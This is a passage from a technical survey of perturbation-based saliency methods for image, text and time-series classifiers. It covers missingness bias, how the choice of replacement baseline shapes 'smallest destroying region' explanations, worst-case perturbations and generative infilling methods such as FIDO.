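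Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations. On 512 images, Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest. Accuracy fell to 33.4% when LIME had ranked them using layer masking, compared with 60.9% using grey patches and 70.1% using black ones. Greying out the patches in the test should, if anything, have favoured the explanations made with grey.

Layer masking loses its advantage when the network was trained on images with grey patches. Some common training recipes cover parts of the images with grey to make the network more robust. When patches were removed at random, a ResNet-50 trained this way had an average accuracy of 72.3% with grey patches and 60.5% with layer masking. Grey also did better on EfficientNet and MobileNet, two other networks trained on such images. The best way to remove a patch therefore depends on how the classifier was trained, which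 someone explaining another person's model may not know.

### Outlines that reveal the class

A mask that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses still has the shape of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether ResNet-50 uses such outlines by masking exactly the object in images it had classified correctly. For "sunglasses" and "obelisk", accuracy fell much less with black or grey masks than with layer masking. The colour probably helped too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks are usually grey.

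One experiment isolated the effect of shape by cutting each mask into quarters and swapping them diagonally. This keeps the masked area the same but breaks up the outline. It also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise. If accuracy rises only a little, the intact outline was probably helping the network.

On average, breaking up the outline raised accuracy most with layer masking, which suggests that layer masking reveals the least about the outline. With black or grey masks, accuracy even fell for some classes. For example, the network recognized T-shirts better from a T-shirt-shaped hole than with part of the T-shirt showing.

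When a masked object's outline is enough to preserve the label, the object looks unnecessary. The search for the smallest destroying region then has to mask some of the surroundings too, which makes them look more important than they are.

The replacement can also add evidence for another class. When the bird in an image was covered in black, ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse as a "black grouse", and a bee-eater, a colourful bird, as a kite or a vulture. The object then seems more necessary than it is, because the label changed partly in response to the black shape.

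Training on grey patches doesn't fully remove this effect. The ResNet-50 trained this way handled missing areas well, but for classes such as "sunglasses" and "megalith" it still seemed to use the shape of the mask.

### What the model computes and what it learned

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal argue that a drop in score is unambiguous for one fixed model, because part of the input was replaced and that model's output changed. They are replying to critics of removal, who often say that nobody can tell whether the missing evidence or the unfamiliar image caused the drop. A model trained on such inputs might have given a different output, but it would be a different model.

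Hase and colleagues think explanations are misleading when they rely on masked inputs unlike the training data. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence, but on these inputs the output also depends heavily on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's choice of settings. They call an explanation "socially misaligned" when it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect.

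They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain its answer for "excellent", one replaces the word with a placeholder and measures how much the predicted probability changes. The placeholder never appears in the sentiment data, so the model can't have learned from that data how to classify it. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "excellent" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but one gives the placeholder 0.50 and the other 0.95. Replacing the word lowers the probability by 0.48 in one model and 0.03 in the other, although both learned the same thing about "excellent".

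One remedy, counterfactual training, adds a masked copy of every text to the training data. Each copy keeps the original label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. When those words contain no useful evidence, the model does best by giving each label a probability close to its overall frequency. A drop in confidence after masking is then easier to interpret, because the model has learned what to predict when evidence is missing.

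This reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. The method of removing words also made almost no difference to accuracy, whereas it had mattered a great deal for ordinary models.

Removing the selected words now reduced the model's confidence much less. On the BoolQ dataset, the drop achieved by parallel local search shrank from 72.8 to 47.8 points. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal sends the confidence to an extreme. But a model trained to answer from a few words may also learn to use more of the available evidence, in which case more words really do have to be removed to destroy its answer.

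Random factors may still have an influence after counterfactual training, which Hase and colleagues tested only on text classifiers. Unlike EVAL-X, counterfactual training explains the model that makes the predictions, but it has to happen before that model goes into use, so it can't explain one already trained in the ordinary way.

Research on Shapley values offers a defence of unfamiliar inputs. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the credit for a prediction. To calculate it, one reveals the features one by one, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. This requires a value for each incomplete set of features $S$. Sarpong and Commey describe two definitions:

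$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

The interventional value on the left fills the missing features $\bar S$ with reference values $X'$, whether or not those values fit the visible features. The conditional value on the right averages only over inputs that match the visible features, so it uses only inputs from the data distribution. The two values are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

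Suppose again that a model's two inputs are always equal in the data, either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first input and ignores the second. The values for the example (1, 1) are as follows.

| Visible inputs | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional values give the first input 0.5 credit and the second none. The conditional values give each input 0.25, so half the credit goes to an input that the model doesn't use. This is the main argument for using unfamiliar inputs, because when two features always occur together, only an input that separates them can show which one the model uses. To find out whether a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow, someone has to test it on a bear without snow, even if no training photograph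 shows a bear without snow.

A second model shows why this doesn't answer Hase and colleagues. It returns the first input plus five times the difference between the first and the second. The two inputs are equal in every example in the data, so both models give identical answers there. Changing the second input of (1, 1) to 0 leaves the first model's output at 1 but raises the second model's to 6. The intervention correctly shows that the second model's calculation depends on the second input. But the factor of five had no effect on any training example, so the model can't have learned it from the data.

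Both sides can therefore be right about the same masked image. A program's answers to strange inputs are part of what it computes, so they are useful for, say, predicting how it will fail, but there is good reason to distrust them as a guide to what it learned to treat as evidence. The bear without snow is a better test of what the program learned than a black, bear-shaped hole, because the training photographs contain other animals on grass and rock but no such holes.

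### Measuring and correcting the bias

When retraining isn't possible, another option is to adjust the outputs for masked images. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) multiply each class probability by an "inlier score" between 0 and 1, which estimates how well the masked image fits the training data. If a masked image has an inlier score of 0.3, a class probability of 0.9 becomes 0.27.

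This makes sense for a method that looks for regions with a high score. In a search for a destroying region, it could favour masks that make the image look strange, because the probability seems to have fallen to 0.27 even though the classifier still gives the class 0.9.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that the edits used in explanations make a model's probabilities systematically unreliable. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 80% of the inputs for which it reports a probability of 0.8. The paper proves that poor calibration harms the explanations and proposes a method called ReCalX to recalibrate the model's probabilities on edited inputs.

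*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) addresses the drift towards particular classes. In one of its examples, a vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but answered "healthy" after black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible.

To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class before and after random masking. If $p_k$ is the share of ordinary images labelled $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of masked ones, the bias is

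$$\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

If a model labels 50% of all scans "tumour" before masking and 20% afterwards, the bias is 0.2 log 0.4 + 0.8 log 1.6, or about 0.19. The bias is zero if masking doesn't change these shares.

The measure can miss errors that cancel out. If masking changes 100 scans from "tumour" to "healthy" and another 100 the other way, the share of each prediction stays the same, so the measured bias is zero. It can also count reasonable answers as bias, such as "healthy" when the mask covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues report that the drift persisted even when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely, so hidden tumours can't explain all of it.

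Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and transforms its class scores $z$ into $Wz + b$. Training fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected scores for a masked image give the same label the model gave the complete image. For instance, if black patches always add 2 points to the "healthy" score, $b$ can subtract them. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to learn, and training took at most five seconds. Unlike mask searches, the training problem has no poor local solutions to get stuck in.

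The bias grows with the masked area, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level of masking. In tests on medical images, text and tables, these separate corrections often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did. They also often did better than changing a vision transformer to ignore the masked patches. A single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) explained the corrected model better, as measured by how well the highest-ranked patches preserved its confidence.

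Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, because a simple change to the outputs can remove much of it. That conclusion depends on measuring the bias only by overall class shares. The correction uses only the class scores, so if a scan with a visible tumour and one with a covered tumour produce the same scores, their corrected scores will also be the same.

With two classes, a correction that only adds a constant shifts the predicted class's lead by the same amount for every mask of a given size. The most damaging region of that size stays the same, but the search for a destroying region may have to mask a larger area to change the label. A correction that uses the full matrix can also change which region does the most damage.

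MCal's training target is also poorly suited to such a search. The target is the model's prediction for the complete scan, so a scan predicted as "tumour" keeps that target when a mask covers the whole tumour. The correction therefore learns to preserve the original prediction even when the evidence for it is masked, which could make a destroying region look larger than it is.

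## How the replacement value changes the answer

A smallest destroying region always belongs to a particular baseline, even when missingness bias plays no part. A linear model with two inputs is enough to show this. Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, with brightness 0 and 1, and the score for its class is

$$-6A + 4B$$

The full image scores 4, and the answer counts as destroyed once the score falls below 1.5.

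| Baseline | Score without A | Score without B | Score without both | Smallest destroying region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 4 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 0.4 (dark grey) | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.8 | A and B together |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 1 | 2 | −1 | A |

Replacing a region changes the score by its weight times the change in brightness. B contributes all 4 points, so painting it black removes them. A contributes none because it is already black. But A has a negative weight, so the answer also depends on A staying dark. We can't detect this with a black baseline, which leaves A unchanged. Each region in the last column is correct for its own baseline.

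*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about ranking the pixels of a linear model. When zero replaces the removed pixels, the best ranking uses each pixel's weight times its value, which is what occlusion and integrated gradients compute. When removal means adding random noise, the best ranking no longer depends on the pixel's value, and methods that use only the gradient perform best. In the two-region model, noise between 0 and 1 adds 0.5 on average. Noise on A lowers the average score to 1, while noise on B raises it to 6.

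### Constant colours, blur and noise

Replacing a pixel that already has the baseline colour changes nothing, so the smallest destroying region never includes it. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh et al., 2020) proves the corresponding result for deletion scores, and notes that explanations using a black baseline often leave out dark objects, such as a dark dog. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reports the same problem with integrated gradients, which did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. Changing the baseline colour only changes which pixels are left out. For example, a grey baseline would miss a grey elephant.

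Even "a baseline of zero" can mean two colours. Before an image reaches a typical ImageNet network, a program scales its values to between 0 and 1, then subtracts each colour channel's average and divides by its standard deviation. Zero is black before this step but a brownish grey after it, with red, green and blue values of about 124, 116 and 104 out of 255.

A constant colour can also add evidence for a class, as black patches did for "crossword puzzle". In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, green suggests grass and so favours classes such as "giraffe". The search may then stop too early on a photograph of a seal, and it has to remove more from a photograph of a giraffe.

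Blurring leaves smooth areas almost unchanged, whatever their colour. Fine black and white stripes turn grey, but evenly lit sand with a brightness of 200 stays at 200. This is why seashores and mountains remain recognisable when blurred. Regions found with blur therefore tend to cover fine texture, and on a smooth scene the region may have to be very large.

Random noise leaves some pixels almost unchanged, because their replacement values happen to be close to the originals. If values run from 0 to 1 and the noise is uniform, about one in ten replacements falls within 0.05 of the original. A new draw of noise leaves different pixels almost unchanged. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried moving every value as far as possible within the permitted range. This changes every pixel, but it turns a bright bird on a dark background into a black bird on a white one, with an outline as clear as before.

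### How much the choice matters in practice

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines for integrated gradients on Inception V4, a convolutional network. For 1,000 correctly classified images, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either the average colour or a blurred copy, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. Baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels. In another test, they removed a single box around the centre of each attribution map, and all the baselines did about equally well, only slightly better than a random map. They reached no conclusion about which baseline was best. Integrated gradients rank pixels rather than search for a region, but the blurring result suggests that an explanation looks better when its baseline matches the way the test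 removes pixels.

Hsieh and colleagues show that this effect can be strong. They explained a network's predictions for 100 handwritten digits, white on black. Every method that needs a single baseline used black. They then removed up to 45% of the pixels in order of importance, testing five replacement values. The table gives the area under the curve of the class score during removal, so a lower number means the score fell faster. The counterfactual method looks for a nearby input with a different label, and expected gradients average integrated gradients over many baselines. The worst-case method, explained below, is Hsieh and colleagues' own.

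| Method | 0 (black) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 66 | 116 | 271 | 482 | 648 |
| Deletion game | 363 | 442 | 549 | 709 | 824 |
| Counterfactual | 841 | 354 | 91 | 89 | 101 |
| Expected gradients | 139 | 161 | 195 | 251 | 311 |
| Worst-case change | 252 | 91 | 156 | 177 | 224 |
| Random order | 453 | 426 | 393 | 451 | 496 |

SHAP came first when pixels were replaced with black and did worse than a random order when they were replaced with white. The counterfactual method did the opposite, and the deletion game's masks beat a random order only with black. SHAP probably did badly with white because, with a black baseline, it can rank only the white strokes, and painting those white has no effect. The counterfactual method probably did badly with black because it can also choose black background pixels where a new stroke would change the digit, and painting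 those black has no effect.

Jain and colleagues used LIME to make explanations for ResNet-50 with each of eight baseline colours, then compared the highest-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. They measured agreement as the number of patches two explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two random sets of 20 out of 196 patches share about two on average, an agreement of about 0.05. The ResNet-50 explanations agreed hardly more than random ones did.

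The vision transformer's explanations were identical for every colour only because dropping tokens involves no colour, so the agreement doesn't show that they are right. LIME also removes patches all over the image, and ResNet-50's missingness bias is strong when patches are removed that way, so the result may overstate how much a single compact region would change with the colour.

A more recent comparison by Picard and colleagues covered more methods, applying over 15 to more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced pixels in the input to a ResNet50 using 11 baselines, including constant colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline, and a vision transformer gave similarly unstable results.

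Picard and colleagues also measured two properties of a good baseline: it should remove the evidence and keep the image familiar to the network. They measured removal by how far the class scores fell, and familiarity by comparing the network's internal description of the edited image with its description of the nearest training image. Among the existing baselines, those that removed more evidence also produced less familiar images. Most also weren't neutral, since the network usually still predicted some class with confidence when the baseline filled the entire picture.

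### Inputs with no neutral value

Grey at least looks neutral to people, but in many other kinds of data, every value means something. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk and has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Replacing a normal reading with zero to hide it would make this model predict a high risk. A zero baseline would also give no importance to a blood sugar reading that really was zero.

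Researchers often standardise such data, so that zero stands for the average reading. Replacing a value with the average is less extreme, but an average reading can still be evidence that a patient is healthy.

Pan, Hu and Zhu (2020), in *Series Saliency*, applied the smallest destroying region to forecasts of quantities such as electricity use. They arrange several series in a grid, with time along one side, and treat the grid as an image. They then look for a small, smooth mask that makes the forecast error as large as possible, since a forecast has no class probability to destroy. This makes the replacement value especially important. If a city's midday electricity use is replaced with zero, the forecast may be far off because the model treated the zero as a real reading, even if the original reading was unremarkable.

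Pan and colleagues offer three replacements for a masked value: a constant, noise or blur. Their formula for the constant leaves the value unchanged, which is probably a misprint, because elsewhere they describe setting values to zero. They add the noise to the original value, so weak noise leaves most of the information in place.

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Dynamask, which replaces each reading with a value computed from readings at nearby times. It can use a blur along the time axis, a moving average, or an average of past readings only. If a patient's heart rate is 80, 80, 120, 80 and 80, the average over all five readings is 88. Replacing the middle reading with 88 removes most of the spike, whereas replacing it with zero would mean the heart had stopped.

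Replacing readings with a moving average has the same weakness as blurring a photograph. If the heart rate is 150 throughout, the moving average is also 150, and the replacement changes nothing. This may have affected Crabbé and van der Schaar's test on intensive-care patients, in which a network predicted death from 31 measurements taken over 48 hours. They searched for the 10% of readings whose replacement changed the prediction most, using a moving average wide enough to cover all 48 hours. A patient whose blood pressure is always dangerously low still has dangerously low blood pressure after such a replacement. When they replaced the selected readings with the patient's own average, the prediction shifted more than with any competing method, but it rarely switched between death and survival. Most of the selected regions were therefore not destroying regions for that baseline.

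Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested how much the result depends on the type of averaging. On artificial data where they knew which inputs mattered, masks made with the three replacements agreed on 80% to 85% of inputs. About a third of the inputs mattered, and two random masks that each select a third would agree on 56%, so the agreement is above chance but less impressive than it sounds. All three replacements are local averages, so the test doesn't show what would happen if inputs were replaced with zero. Crabbé and van der Schaar also used these masks to find inputs to keep, not inputs to remove.

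*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) builds on Dynamask by learning the replacement value instead of fixing it in advance. In a search for a destroying region, this would give the optimiser another way to change the prediction without removing the evidence for it.

Removing a word can change the meaning of the remaining text, even though Jain and colleagues write that words, unlike objects in images, are easy to remove. Deleting "not" from "the film was not bad" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so a classifier may change its answer because of the new statement, not only because a word is missing. Replacing the word with a placeholder, called a mask token, avoids this, but a model's response to an unfamiliar placeholder is partly arbitrary, as the example of "excellent" showed.

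Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, and a program can also replace those numbers directly. Hsieh and colleagues replaced them with random numbers when they tested explanations of a text classifier. Like a list of zeros, a random list usually corresponds to no word, so it is no closer than the placeholder to the inputs the model was trained on.

### Averaging over baselines

If any single baseline is arbitrary, one remedy is to average the results over many. Sturmfels and colleagues describe expected gradients, a method that does this with baselines drawn from the training images. In the table above, its score varied much less than SHAP's and was always better than a random order's.

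Averaging still requires choosing which baselines to include, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-region model, drawing the baseline evenly between 0 and 1 gives an average score of 1 without A and 2 without B, so the answer is A. Drawing it between 0 and 0.5 gives 2.5 without A and 1 without B, so the answer becomes B. For a linear model, averaging over baselines is the same as using the average baseline.

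The average also doesn't show how much the result varies between draws. With replacement values drawn between 0 and 1, replacing A destroys the answer 58% of the time and replacing B does so 37.5% of the time. Reporting these percentages would give the user more information than naming only A.

Expected gradients, which use training images as baselines, often exaggerate the importance of irrelevant background, according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). They also need more computation, because an average over many baselines takes longer to converge.

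Picard and colleagues instead try to construct one baseline that is neutral for a particular network. They optimise a picture until all the inputs to the network's last layer are close to zero, so that layer has nothing to base a prediction on. They also match the picture's amounts of fine and coarse detail to those of an average photograph. The resulting pictures look very different between networks. These pictures offered a better compromise between removing evidence and staying familiar than the other baselines.

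There can be more than one neutral picture in this sense. Suppose the last layer of the two-region model receives a single number, $-6A + 4B$. This is zero when both regions are black, but also when A is 2/3 and B is 1. With the black baseline, the destroying region is B. With the second baseline, replacing B changes nothing and replacing A lowers the score to zero, so the destroying region is A. Picard and colleagues point out that the optimisation may also miss the best picture.

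### Making the baseline part of the question

Another option is to accept that the answer depends on the replacement value and have the user state what the image is being compared with. Integrated gradients already work this way, because their importance values add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. In the two-region model, B explains why the image scores higher than a black one, while A explains most of why it scores higher than a mid-grey one.

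*GANMEX* describes the choice of baseline as an afterthought in most research, and proposes explanations that compare the predicted class with one chosen alternative. For example, explaining why a network answered "husky" and not "wolf" takes a different baseline from explaining why it answered "husky" and not "sled".

This works well when there is a natural comparison. A doctor who wants to know why a model predicts high risk for a patient can use a typical healthy patient's readings as the replacement values. It helps less when someone only wants to know what a classifier relied on in a photograph, because that question doesn't determine whether the replacement should be black, grey or a blur.

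### Allowing the worst change inside the region

Hsieh and colleagues do without a baseline altogether. They ask how small a change, confined to region $R$, is enough to change the label:

$$\epsilon_R = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \kappa(x + \delta) \neq c \;\text{ and }\; \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin R$$

As before, $\kappa$ gives the model's label and $c$ is the original label. The length of the change, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. A region matters more when a smaller change inside it is enough to alter the label.

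In the two-region model, brightening A from 0 to about 0.42 destroys the answer, while B has to darken from 1 to 0.375, a change of about 0.63. The method therefore ranks A first, even though B supplies the whole score. For a linear model, this ranking depends only on the size of the weights, not on the regions' brightness. The method finds the region where the answer is easiest to change, which isn't always the region that supports it.

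The method's advantage is that it can detect when the absence of something is evidence for a label. For example, an image shows a 7 partly because certain pixels are black. When Hsieh and colleagues asked why a network had labelled a digit "7" and not "9", the method marked the black area at the upper left, where an extra stroke would close the loop of a 9. When they asked why not "2", it marked the lower right, where a 2 has its base.

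Enlarging a region cannot increase $\epsilon_R$, so Hsieh and colleagues fix the number of pixels and look for the set with the smallest value. Their search adds pixels in stages, each time estimating how much every remaining pixel would help on average when combined with random sets of the others. This lets it find pixels that matter only together. On handwritten digits, $\epsilon_R$ summed over regions of different sizes was 83 for this search, 172 for an ordinary greedy search and 194 for random pixels. On ImageNet, the search scored 44.0 and a plain gradient map 45.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

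An adversarial attack estimates the smallest change, so the true value may be lower than its estimate. The larger problem is that a region can score well because the network is easy to fool there, as with contrastive explanations. Hsieh and colleagues reply that the regions they found still looked meaningful, and their photographs show compact areas on the objects, but this is a judgement by eye. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects that such methods cannot guarantee that the changed inputs stay within the model's distribution.

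The explanations are also unstable. Hsieh and colleagues changed each digit slightly and recorded the largest share of the selected pixels that dropped out of the explanation. This share was 61% for their method, 38% for the deletion game and 20% for expected gradients. They think the instability reflects the network's own sensitivity and suggest using a more robust network or smoothing the explanation.

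Finally, the user has to choose how to measure the size of a change. This choice matters fairly little for pixels on a common scale, but it can determine the result for medical records, where the number for the same change in blood sugar is 18 times as large in milligrams per decilitre as in millimoles per litre.

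## Filling the hole with generated content

Hsieh and colleagues avoid choosing a baseline by allowing the worst possible change inside the region. Another approach allows only likely changes, by filling the hole with content that fits the rest of the picture. This content comes from a generative model, which has learned from many photographs what tends to appear together. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* uses this approach to find the region that would change the output most if replaced by plausible alternatives.

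### Averaging over what could have been there

Usually many different contents would fit the hole, so the method averages over them. Let $K$ be the visible units, $R$ the removed ones, and $P_c$ the classifier's probability for the original class. The score with only $K$ visible becomes

$$f(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_R \sim p(x_R \mid x_K)}\left[P_c(x_K, \hat{x}_R)\right]$$

Suppose a mask hides the head of a robin. Seven out of ten plausible fillings show a robin's head, and the classifier gives "robin" a probability of 0.9 for these. The other three show another bird's head, and the probability is 0.2. The score is the average over all ten, 0.69.

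This is the conditional value from the debate about Shapley values. As Sarpong and Commey point out, it requires an estimate of how the missing inputs depend on the visible ones. Nobody knows this dependence for photographs, so a generative model has to approximate it.

In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues used this average for one patch at a time. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), they drew the fillings from a Gaussian distribution fitted to pixel values, which is about the simplest infilling possible. The method tries several fillings at each patch position and runs the classifier on each one, so 625 positions with ten fillings each take 6,250 runs. Like occlusion, it also misses evidence that appears twice in the picture.

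### FIDO

Chang and colleagues search over whole regions instead. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel $i$ a probability $q_i$ of being kept and adjusts these probabilities in repeated rounds:

1. Draw a batch of masks, in which each pixel is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Fill the removed pixels of each masked image with the generative model.
3. Run the classifier on the filled images.
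4. Change the probabilities in the direction that improves the objective.

The masks contain only zeros and ones because an infilling model requires each pixel to be marked as either missing or present. It cannot handle a pixel that is 40% removed.

In the notation used here, the search for a destroying region minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\hat{x}}\left[s(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i)\right], \qquad s = \log \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c}$$

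where $\tilde{x}$ is the filled image. The search for a sufficient region reverses the sign of $s$ and penalises the kept pixels. The paper prints these two size penalties the other way round. With its own mask convention, the destroying search would then do best by removing everything and the preserving search by keeping everything, so the penalties have probably changed places.

A random choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so FIDO replaces it with a smooth approximation called the Concrete distribution:

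$$m_i = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\left[\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} + \log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i}\right]\right)$$

Here $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ maps its input to the same range, and $T$ is 0.1. If $q_i$ is 0.7, a draw of $u_i = 0.4$ gives a mask value of 0.99 and a draw of 0.2 gives 0.005. The mask value is above 0.5 in 70% of draws, matching $q_i$, and it changes smoothly with $q_i$. The gradients are slightly biased because the mask values are not exactly 0 or 1.

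Every probability starts at 0.5. After 300 batches, which take about a minute per image, the probabilities themselves form the saliency map.

Adding a generator to the 2017 deletion game didn't work as well as using FIDO with the same generator. The 2017 mask has intermediate values, so Chang and colleagues had to pick a cut-off below which a pixel counted as missing. On 1,000 images, the localisation error ranged from 57.5% to 90.2% depending on the cut-off, compared with 52.1% for FIDO.

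### A better saliency score and a worse localisation error

Chang and colleagues compared six ways to fill the hole, using a ResNet classifier and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Filling | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colour | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
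| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Contextual attention network | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The last two are neural networks trained to complete images, and the contextual attention network produces the sharper fillings. Its saliency metric was the best in the comparison, ahead of Dabkowski and Gal's masking model (0.076) and boxes drawn by people (0.392). It beat mean colour by 0.857, the same improvement that shrinking the crop to less than half its size would make if the classifier's confidence stayed the same.

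But its localisation error was the worst of the six, ten points higher than using a box in the centre of the image (46.9%). Chang and colleagues don't treat this as a failure, because FIDO looks for a small region that keeps the classifier's confidence, whereas people draw boxes around whole objects. A map that marks only the front 40% of a goose overlaps too little with the box around the goose to count as correct. A map may also mark useful surroundings, such as the net around a fish.

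This defence is reasonable, and a later comparison supports it. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) measured an error of only 27.9% for FIDO with the same generator. They tested 2,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and for each method they chose the cut-off that gave the best boxes on separate images. Chang and colleagues had used a fixed cut-off of 0.5. A large part of the 57.0% error may therefore come from how the map was turned into a box.

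All the scores in the table come from the search for a sufficient region, which Chang and colleagues preferred, and the saliency metric tests only sufficiency. So these results are good evidence that infilling helps to find small sufficient regions, but not that it finds better destroying regions.

### Generative versions of older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen argue that infilling suits the search for a destroying region better than the search for a sufficient one. To test a destroying region, the generator only has to continue the background across where the object was, which is close to what it learned in training. Testing a sufficient region requires an entire background generated from the object alone, which the contextual attention network had not learned to do. When they gave it only the bird from a photograph, it pasted feathers and beaks into the background.

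They also tested how well different fillings remove an object by cutting the bird out of 1,000 photographs and running another classifier, Inception-v3, on the filled images. It recognised 92.3% of the original photographs. It still recognised 26.4% when blur filled the hole, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated content and 4.4% with noise. Generated content removed more evidence than blur or grey and looked far more natural than noise.

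Agarwal and Nguyen then put the generator into three existing methods: the sliding patch of the occlusion test, LIME, and MP2. MP2 is a simplified deletion game that starts from the complete image and, at each step, removes the two cells of a 28 by 28 grid with the largest gradients. It stops when the class probability falls to chance level, 0.001 for ImageNet, so it returns a destroying region for a very strict threshold. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where lower is better in both columns. For the deletion score, they set the removed pixels to grey.

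| Method | Filling | Localisation error | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | Grey | 41.9% | 0.200 |
| Sliding patch | Generated | 39.0% | 0.177 |
| LIME | Grey | 28.1% | 0.136 |
| LIME | Generated | 26.6% | 0.117 |
| Deletion game of 2017 | Blur | 29.4% | 0.165 |
| MP2 | Blur | 24.4% | 0.153 |
| MP2 | Generated | 24.0% | 0.131 |

Generated content improved every method on both measures. But for the deletion game, nearly all of the improvement in localisation came from the simpler search, and the generator added only 0.4 points. Phang and colleagues also found that infilling had a small effect on localisation for masking models. The generator made a larger difference to the deletion score. That test used grey, so it didn't favour explanations made with generated content.

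The generator seems to help by reducing missingness bias. When LIME greyed out parts of the image, the classifier gave about a fifth of the edited images one of just three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. With generated content, the labels were spread almost evenly. A grey patch entirely outside the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a generated patch.

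### Replacing diseased tissue with healthy tissue

In medical images, healthy tissue is a natural replacement for the masked region. If a classifier finds a tumour in a scan, one can ask which tissue would have to look healthy for the finding to disappear. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, searched for the smallest such region in mammograms, one image at a time, and filled it using a network trained only on healthy scans.

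Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020) trained a masking model for the same task in a follow-up, *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*. They define the map as the smallest connected region whose replacement brings the probability of disease below the classifier's threshold, which is the constrained form of the smallest destroying region. The model produces 75 maps a second, while the earlier search takes 27 seconds per map.

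Both studies also checked the infilling network by measuring the probability that the classifier ranks a random scan with a mass above a random healthy one. It was 0.89 on unedited scans. After infilling healthy tissue it was 0.88 in the first study and 0.89 in the second, so the infilling itself hardly disturbed the classifier. After infilling the masses it fell to 0.83 and 0.86. The drop is small for an edit meant to remove the evidence, perhaps because the holes had random positions and left part of each mass visible.

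Lenis and colleagues' maps covered about 7% of the breast on average and located 45% of the masses that experts had marked, although even a slight overlap counted as a success. Grad-CAM located at most 28% and a gradient map at most 30%. Lenis and colleagues didn't compare their maps with masks that fill the region with blur or grey, so the advantage may come from the masking model rather than the healthy-tissue fill.

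Training only on healthy scans makes the generator unlikely to put a tumour back. But it changes the question again, from what could plausibly be in the hole to what would be there in a healthy patient. Ordinary photographs, such as those of a dog or a cup, have no equivalent of healthy scans to train on.

### When the generator puts the evidence back

Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a mask removes the snow, a good generator fills the background with snow again because the husky is still visible. If the mask removes the dog, the generator fills the hole with more snow. The classifier's answer stays the same after both edits, so the snow looks unimportant even though the classifier uses nothing else.

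For example, suppose the polar bear classifier that detects snow gives "polar bear" a probability of 0.95 if there is snow and 0.05 if there isn't, whatever else is in the picture. Suppose also that the generator draws snow in 90% of its fillings when only the bear is visible, and in 5% when nothing is visible.

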